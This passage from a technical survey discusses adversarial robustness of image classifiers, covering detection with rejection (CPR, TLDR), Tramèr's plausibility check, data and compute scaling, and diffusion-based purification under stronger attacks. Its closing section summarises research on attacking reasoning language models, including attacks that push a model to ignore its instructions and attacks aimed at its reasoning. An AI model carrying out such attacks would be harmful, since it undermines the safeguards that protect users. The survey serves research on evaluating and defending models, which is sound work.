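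CPR does not always have the lowest loss. On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, under the ramp with t = 2, CPR with ordinary adversarial training has a loss of 0.133, compared with 0.075 for the confidence-based detector with TRADES. The network can correctly label most perturbed digits at that budget, so rejecting them discards correct answers.

Sheikholeslami's detector had a loss of 0.533 under attack, which means a robust accuracy with detection of 46.7%, while its certified figure was 37%. If the attacked and certified versions were trained similarly, the true robust accuracy with detection lies between these numbers.

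### Training on the test inputs

*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo et al., 2024) turns its theorem on transduction, or learning from unlabelled test inputs, into a practical method called Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection (TLDR).

The proof of the theorem, given earlier, uses a point z a third of the way from the clean input x to the received input x̂. A third is the smallest fraction that works. Suppose instead that z lies a fraction t of the way, and that the learner has a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere within tε of z. If nobody has perturbed the input, then z, x and x̂ are the same point. The detector must accept it, so its search radius can be at most tε. If an attacker has used the full budget, z and x̂ are (1 − t)ε apart. The argument then needs the balls around z and x̂ to share a point, which requires

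(1 − t)ε ≤ tε + tε, and therefore t ≥ 1/3.

A larger fraction would also work, but only if a more robust classifier exists. Since z can be tε from x and the ball around z extends another tε, the classifier has to be robust at 2tε. With t = 1/3 this is 2ε/3, the condition in the theorem.

Because the learner does not know z, it needs a classifier that gives the same label to every point within ε of x̂. Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that such a classifier exists if some classifier is perfectly robust at 2ε, the same condition as for transduction without rejection. Under the weaker condition, the learner may not find one.

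One useful exception occurs when only a single classifier fits the training data and any possible z. The learner can safely choose it because the right classifier must be among the candidates. For example, suppose the clean inputs are −1 and 1, with different labels, and each classifier splits the line at a whole number. Once the training data contain both inputs, only the split at 0 leaves enough room on either side. An attacker with a budget just under 1.5 can move both inputs to 0, so no learner that must always answer can expect to do better than chance. The learner with rejection uses the split at 0 and rejects everything within 1/2 of it. An attacker starting from either input cannot get past this region.

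TLDR replaces the search for a suitable classifier with ordinary training, in two steps:

1. Train the network adversarially on the labelled training images. In the second half of training, add a term for the test images that penalizes the network if its own prediction changes anywhere within ε of them.
2. Run PGD around each test image and reject the image if PGD finds another label within a chosen radius. The experiments use ε/4, not the ε/3 of the theory, because the results depend little on the radius.

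The delay in the first step lets the network learn reasonable predictions before training makes them stable. Neither step is guaranteed to work, since training may not produce the required classifier and PGD may miss a second label.

### How robust TLDR is

An attacker cannot run PGD on TLDR's final model, because the defender trains it after receiving the attacked images and keeps the random choices in training private. Palumbo and colleagues therefore adapted the GMSA attack. In each of 10 rounds, the attacker trains a copy of the defence on the current test images, then looks for perturbations that fool the copies trained so far. The attacker uses a loss that favours both a wrong label and enough distance from the decision boundary to avoid rejection. Finally, the attacker leaves an image unperturbed if the defence seems more likely to fail on the clean version.

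The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ResNet-20 is a small network, and WideResNet-28-10 is a much larger one.

| Defence | Strongest attack reported | Robust accuracy | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 44.8% | none |
| Adversarial training with rejection | PGD aimed at both classifier and detector | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| Best method with transduction only | GMSA | 54.1% | none |
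| Rejectron | GMSA, adapted to it | 14.5% | none |
| TLDR, ResNet-20 | GMSA with the new loss | 73.9% | 20.8% |
| TLDR, WideResNet-28-10 | GMSA with the new loss | 81.6% | 11.1% |

Rejectron, a 2020 algorithm by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, trains a second network to distinguish test images from training images and rejects those that look like test images. On CIFAR-10, it worked best when it rejected nothing.

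A test that removed each of TLDR's two components in turn shows where its advantage comes from. These figures are for ResNet-20 under GMSA:

| | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Without training on test images | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| With training on test images | 51.6% | 73.9% |

Rejection adds about 21 points of robust accuracy, while training on the test images adds at most 1.4. On MNIST with rejection, training on them lowered robust accuracy from 97.5% to 96.7%.

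Some of TLDR's apparent robustness also comes from hiding the final model. The network in the top left cell has only ordinary adversarial training, yet it scores 51.6% here, compared with 44.8% for the baseline under AutoAttack. GMSA attacks copies of the model, and a perturbation that fools a copy does not always fool the original. This protection holds if the defender retrains for every batch, but disappears if the attacker can obtain the final model and submit images to it again.

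The measure is also easier to satisfy than robust risk with detection. The defence sees each test image in only one version, clean or perturbed, and the attacker must choose which before the final model exists. A defence that would reject the clean image is not penalised if the attacker sends the perturbed one, so the 81.6% is not directly comparable with records for ordinary classifiers. In their 2023 version, Palumbo and colleagues noted that 73.9% was below the 79% limit set by Tramèr's plausibility check at the time. The newer 81.6% exceeds that limit, but the check does not strictly apply to a model that changes with each batch.

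### Two figures for the same baseline

The value of rejection on its own is less certain, because the 2024 paper gives two figures for adversarial training with rejection on CIFAR-10. The figure is 63.4% in the main comparison but 45.8% in a separate comparison of attack methods, although both use PGD with the same rejection-aware loss. The second comparison does not use a different kind of defence, since the 2023 version describes its model as adversarial training with rejection.

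Neither version explains the gap. The two results may come from different training runs or settings. If they are for the same network, the lower figure is correct, because robust accuracy depends on the most successful attack. In the separate comparison, even an attack that ignored the detector reduced the figure to 52.4%.

Theorem 4 gives another reason to doubt the higher figure, 63.4%. A detector that reached it at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier that reaches it at 4/255, but the ResNet-20 that Palumbo and colleagues trained for 4/255 reached only 56.4%. This is not a contradiction, because the implied classifier would not be a ResNet-20, but the 63.4% figure needs further tests before it serves as the baseline.

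A third experiment compares the detector with Theorem 5's prediction. Palumbo and colleagues trained networks for a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacked them at that budget, then added the PGD rejection step and attacked them at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Classifier at 4/255 | With rejection at 8/255 | Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 47.8% |
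| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.2% | 60.1% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 30.7% | 30.7% | 18.1% |

With rejection, the networks were as robust at 8/255 as they were at 4/255 without it. Palumbo and colleagues see this as a practical realization of Tramèr's bound, though without its guarantee. The CIFAR-10 figures are also close to the 57% that Chen and colleagues found for CPR, which makes a value in this range more credible than 45.8% or 63.4%.

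The match may be less impressive than it looks. If the search radius was 4/255, as in Theorem 5, the detector fails on a clean image whenever PGD finds another label within 4/255, which is also when the classifier fails under attack. Almost all of the detector's failures could then be clean images that it rejects or mislabels, and it would correctly label only slightly more than half of clean images. CPR avoids this by using a smaller radius, but it needs a network that is robust at a larger budget.

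On MNIST, the factor of two holds even at a budget of 0.6, where correction is impossible because an attacker can turn every digit uniformly grey. At that budget, TLDR kept 96.2% of the robust accuracy that transduction without rejection had at 0.3.

### The cost per image

CPR needs 11 forward and 10 backward passes through the network per image, compared with one forward pass for an ordinary classifier. This amount of computation is practical for most uses.

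The computation TLDR needs per image depends on the size of the batch. Palumbo and colleagues estimate that its training takes at most twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, but the defender has to repeat it for every batch. With their settings, 40 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 10 PGD steps per image, training takes about 26 million gradient computations. That is about 2,600 per image for a batch of 10,000 test images, but a batch of one image would need more than 20 million. They recommend TLDR only when answers can wait for a batch about as large as the training set.

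| Method | Cost per image | Protection against wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bound-based certificate | One computation of bounds | Proven |
| α,β-CROWN on CNN-7 | Up to 1,000 seconds | Proven |
| Counter-Attack, exact | About a core-hour on very small networks | Proven |
| Counter-Attack, seven heuristics | About 0.7 seconds on very small networks | Tested on clean images only |
| CPR | 10 PGD steps | Tested with adaptive attacks |
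| TLDR | 10 PGD steps and a share of the training | Tested with adaptive attacks |

The faster searches also increase the compute an attack needs, but only in proportion to the compute the detector uses. Against CPR, each step of an adaptive attack has to run the detector's 10 PGD steps, so it takes roughly 10 times as much compute as a step against the undefended network. Against TLDR, the attacker has to train a new copy of the defence in each of the 10 rounds. Palumbo and colleagues therefore expect only attackers with substantial resources to succeed, but the same compute requirement makes it hard for other researchers to test the defence.

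## Whether more computation at test time can correct adversarial inputs

Tramèr's plausibility check assumes that slow classifiers are not much easier to make robust than fast ones. If they were, a detector could imply a very robust slow classifier without implying a breakthrough, and failing the check would give little reason to doubt the detector. Tramèr says he does not know whether extra computation can replace extra training data, but he thinks the evidence suggests that it cannot.

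More computation at test time can correct adversarial inputs for some tasks. If learning parity with noise is hard, a slow classifier for the random linear code can correct errors that no fast classifier can. The assumption that extra computation doesn't help therefore has to be limited to data like photographs. It also covers only computation at test time, because Tramèr presumes that unlimited computation during training would help more. He exempts certified defences, since unlimited time would allow anyone to certify a robust classifier by checking every point in the perturbation ball.

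### A task in which computation hardly helps

Tramèr's main theoretical evidence is the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues. Each input is yθ plus random noise, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and θ is an unknown list of d numbers. The noise in each number has standard deviation σ, which grows as d^(1/4). A learner with one labelled example can multiply the input by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

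For example, suppose d is 10,000, every number in θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 6. The weights from one example misclassify fewer than 1% of clean inputs. But an attacker who can change each number in an input by up to 0.25 can make the classifier wrong about 70% of the time, because the weights are mostly noise and the attacker can exploit all of it. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise that errors are very rare, even under attack.

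The lower bound on the number of examples holds for every learner, however slow. Suppose the numbers in θ come from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate μ of θ has entries of typical size √n/σ, as long as n is much smaller than σ². If none of these entries exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract yμ from the input, which leaves y(θ − μ) plus noise. The errors in μ are as likely to be positive as negative, so the result looks the same for both labels and no classifier can do better than guess. The largest of d such entries is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so the attack works when

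n ≤ ε²σ² / (2 log d)

Since σ² grows as √d, this matches the earlier bound of ε²√d/log d up to a constant. Simple averaging needs about log d times as many examples as the bound, so unlimited computation could reduce the number of examples by at most about that factor.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a task with a much larger data requirement. For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, each input has 23 numbers. The first 22 are randomly +1 or −1, and a rule chosen at random from all possible rules labels each of the 4.2 million combinations. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny δ.

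A learner can classify every clean input correctly by reading the sign of the last number. An attacker with a budget of δ can set that number to zero, which leaves the learner with labels only for the combinations in its training data, at most 1.2% of the total. Its robust accuracy is below 51% on average, although a classifier that used the rule would withstand far larger perturbations. By Theorem 4, no learner can do better with a detector at a budget of 2δ.

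### Fitting the training set is not enough

Tramèr's second piece of evidence is that adversarial training achieves 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, the network that did this had 47% robust accuracy and 87% clean accuracy on test images. The optimisation had therefore succeeded, but much of the robustness did not carry over to new images. Prach and Lampert got a similar result with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs cannot change by more than their inputs do.

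They also found that CIFAR-10 resembles their artificial task. They split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much each varies across the dataset. The components after the first 512 account for about 2% of the variation, too little for a robust classifier to rely on. An ordinary network that used only these later components still classified about 85% of test images correctly.

Prach and Lampert separated the effects of data and computation by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

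These results are weaker evidence than the Gaussian theorem because the experiments test only particular kinds of network and training. Many different networks fit the same training images, and a slower method might find one that generalises better.

### Scaling data, models and training

Larger studies also show that computation alone gives small gains. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to training computation raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation would raise a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. However, they used at most one million synthetic images.

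Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used up to 300 million and also varied their quality. They modelled the loss under attack as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and B and E also depend on image quality. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. With high-quality images, the best use of a growing budget is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

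By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher, and it needs less than a third of the computation at test time. In this case, more training data improved robustness more than a larger, slower classifier did.

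Synthetic images complicate the contrast between data and computation, though. The generative models that produce them learned from CIFAR-10's training images, so the method uses computation to get more out of the same photographs. The best network by Bartoldson and colleagues, the RobustBench leader, has a robust accuracy about 27 points higher than the one that Schmidt and colleagues trained. Larger networks and better training methods account for some of the difference, but robustness can evidently improve without new photographs. All of this extra computation happens before test time, so it does not directly contradict Tramèr's assumption.

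Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 perturbed images that this network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%.

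The attack sometimes changed what the picture showed. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted, and 39% of these fooled most of the human judges in the same way as they fooled the network. No amount of computation can reliably recover a label that the image no longer supports. The human study was small, but it suggests that methods should not aim for perfect correction at 8/255.

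*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models and, unlike some other studies, finds that model size matters more than data. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. But its tests use random noise, masks and image corruptions, and do not search for the worst perturbation within a fixed bound.

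*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a more favourable result for adversarial training of text classifiers. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew with exponents of 0.35 to 0.60 on three tasks, so the defence needed relatively less computation as models grew. These attacks have no perturbation budget of the kind Tramèr uses.

### Purification as a practical search

The procedure in Theorem 4 corrects an image by searching nearby for one that the detector accepts. Purification, the closest practical method, uses a generative model to replace the received image with a more natural one, which an ordinary classifier then labels.

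Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. For a received image x̂, the defence looks for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x̂‖²

and passes G(z) to the classifier. This is close to minimum distance decoding, with the generator's possible outputs in place of codewords. But unlike codewords, the generator's outputs may be very close together and still belong to different classes. The classifier may also mislabel G(z), whereas Theorem 4 relies on a robust detector for the label.

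A closer match to the received image is not always safer. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, compared several purifiers on a task that asks whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, with a perturbation budget of 16/255:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, search for a matching image | 97.76% | 10.80% |
| GAN, encoder's guess refined by a search | 99.37% | 26.37% |
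| GAN, encoder's guess alone | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| DiffPure | 93.77% | 90.63% |

The encoder is a network that estimates z in one step. Adding a search improved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy, perhaps because a generator that can match an image very closely can also reproduce the perturbation. The attack in this test only approximated the gradient through each purifier, so the higher robust accuracies may be overestimates.

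DiffPure, the method that Nie and colleagues introduced, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. It has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the received image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 colour steps, about five times the attacker's budget.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise gradually.
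3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise hides the perturbation, and the diffusion model then fills in plausible detail. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as the noise increases. Too much noise also destroys the subject of the picture, so there must be enough to hide the perturbation but not so much that the subject is lost.

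DiffPure moves its input further from the original clean image instead of finding the nearest natural image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that purification increased the ℓ2 distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, and the ℓ∞ distance from about 8/255 to about 81/255. The output is therefore far outside the ball in which a detector for these budgets would guarantee the right label, so the proof of Theorem 4 does not apply to it.

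### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. DiffPure's classifier had only ordinary training, so this seemed to show that computation at test time could replace adversarial training.

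Later evaluations gave much lower figures:

| Evaluation of DiffPure at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | 70.64% |
| PGD with approximate gradients from a shorter purification | 46.84% |
| PGD with full gradients | 45.83% |
| Attack with the random noise held fixed | 16.8% |

The second figure comes from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023). An attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues had saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation, but numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a version of the purification process with fewer denoising steps. They averaged each gradient over 20 random runs and took 200 PGD steps. DiffPure's accuracy under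 PGD had been 74.38% when the gradients came from the adjoint method.

They found similar drops for other purifiers. Robust accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP, another diffusion method, and from 47.18% to zero for DISCO, which does not use diffusion. *ADBM* (2024) computes DiffPure's full gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all, and obtained the third figure in the table. *NADD* (2026) also uses the stricter evaluation for its purification method, but on only 512 images because the attacks take so much computation.

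The last figure, which Liu and Wei cite from an earlier evaluation, shows how much DiffPure depends on randomness. They found that the random noise affected the purified image about 170 times as much as the choice of input within a small neighbourhood, so a gradient computed for one draw of noise is a poor guide to the next draw. With the noise fixed, purification still provided some protection against perturbations, because it shrank the neighbourhood's ℓ2 radius from about 1.0 to 0.24.

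An attacker who cannot predict the noise is in a similar position to one who does not know the secret bits in the detector by Kaul and colleagues. Against such an attacker, the relevant robust accuracy is 45.83%, though a better attack could lower it. An ordinary network's robust accuracy is near zero, so test-time computation does help a network that has no protection of its own. But the result is about 19 points below that of adversarial training on the same design, and the method requires a generative model as well as extra computation.

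### Nine test-time defences

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that adjust either the image or the network for each input. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except those for the correction of internal values, which are for 2/255.

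| What the defence does at test time | Running time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Moves the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Moves the image to raise confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Moves the image until a discriminator finds it less suspicious | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
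| Restores consistency between altered copies of the image | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Minimises a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purifies the image with a jointly trained auxiliary network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Removes noise with a score-based generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects the network's internal values | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

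None of the five defences built on a robust network improved it, and four made it worse. The four defences built on weak networks raised their accuracy, but all remained well below ordinary adversarial training. The defence that raises confidence in the predicted label could not have helped, because it leaves the prediction unchanged and only makes the gradients less useful to an attacker.

AID-Purifier, the defence with a discriminator, most resembles the construction in Theorem 4. Its discriminator is a kind of detector, a network trained to tell adversarial images from clean ones. The defence moves each incoming image 10 PGD steps towards one that the discriminator classifies as clean, staying within a fixed distance of the original. This reduced robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, it raised robust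 accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but Croce and colleagues could exceed 40% there with adversarial training alone.

This failure does not contradict Theorem 4, because the theorem assumes a robust detector, and nothing suggests that this discriminator is robust. If an attacker can fool the detector, a search guided by it can lead to a wrongly labelled image.

The searches in these experiments are also tiny compared with the exhaustive one in Theorem 4, since even the slowest defence takes only 518 times as long as its network. Croce and colleagues' results are good evidence that simple searches of practical length do not make robust classifiers more robust, but much weaker evidence of what unlimited computation could do with a good detector.

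### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models can also use more computation at test time by generating a longer chain of reasoning before answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In many of their tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the models had no adversarial training on these tasks. The paper also reports settings where longer reasoning did not help, and introduces attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

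Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they forced the models to reason for a set length. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust, because harmful content had more chances to appear. If each step had a 0.1% chance of revealing what an attacker wanted, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

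The successes with language models are less relevant to adversarial images than they may seem, even though Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss relate their active defences to experiments of this kind. An attacker often tries to make a language model ignore an instruction, and a model that reasons for longer can compare the attacker's text with that instruction. A slightly altered photograph contains no such conflict. Text attacks also usually have no limit on distance, so they do not test whether a model can correct every point in a ball.

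*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) is closer to the image setting because it mostly tests small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It hypothesizes that test-time computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the training data. Adversarial training increases this resemblance, and in the experiments longer reasoning consistently added more robustness to models that were already robust.

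Croce and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with gains only for weak networks. Purification uses computation to alter the image, while reasoning uses it to work with what the model has already extracted from the image. If the hypothesis is right, a model needs some robustness from training before longer reasoning can add much.
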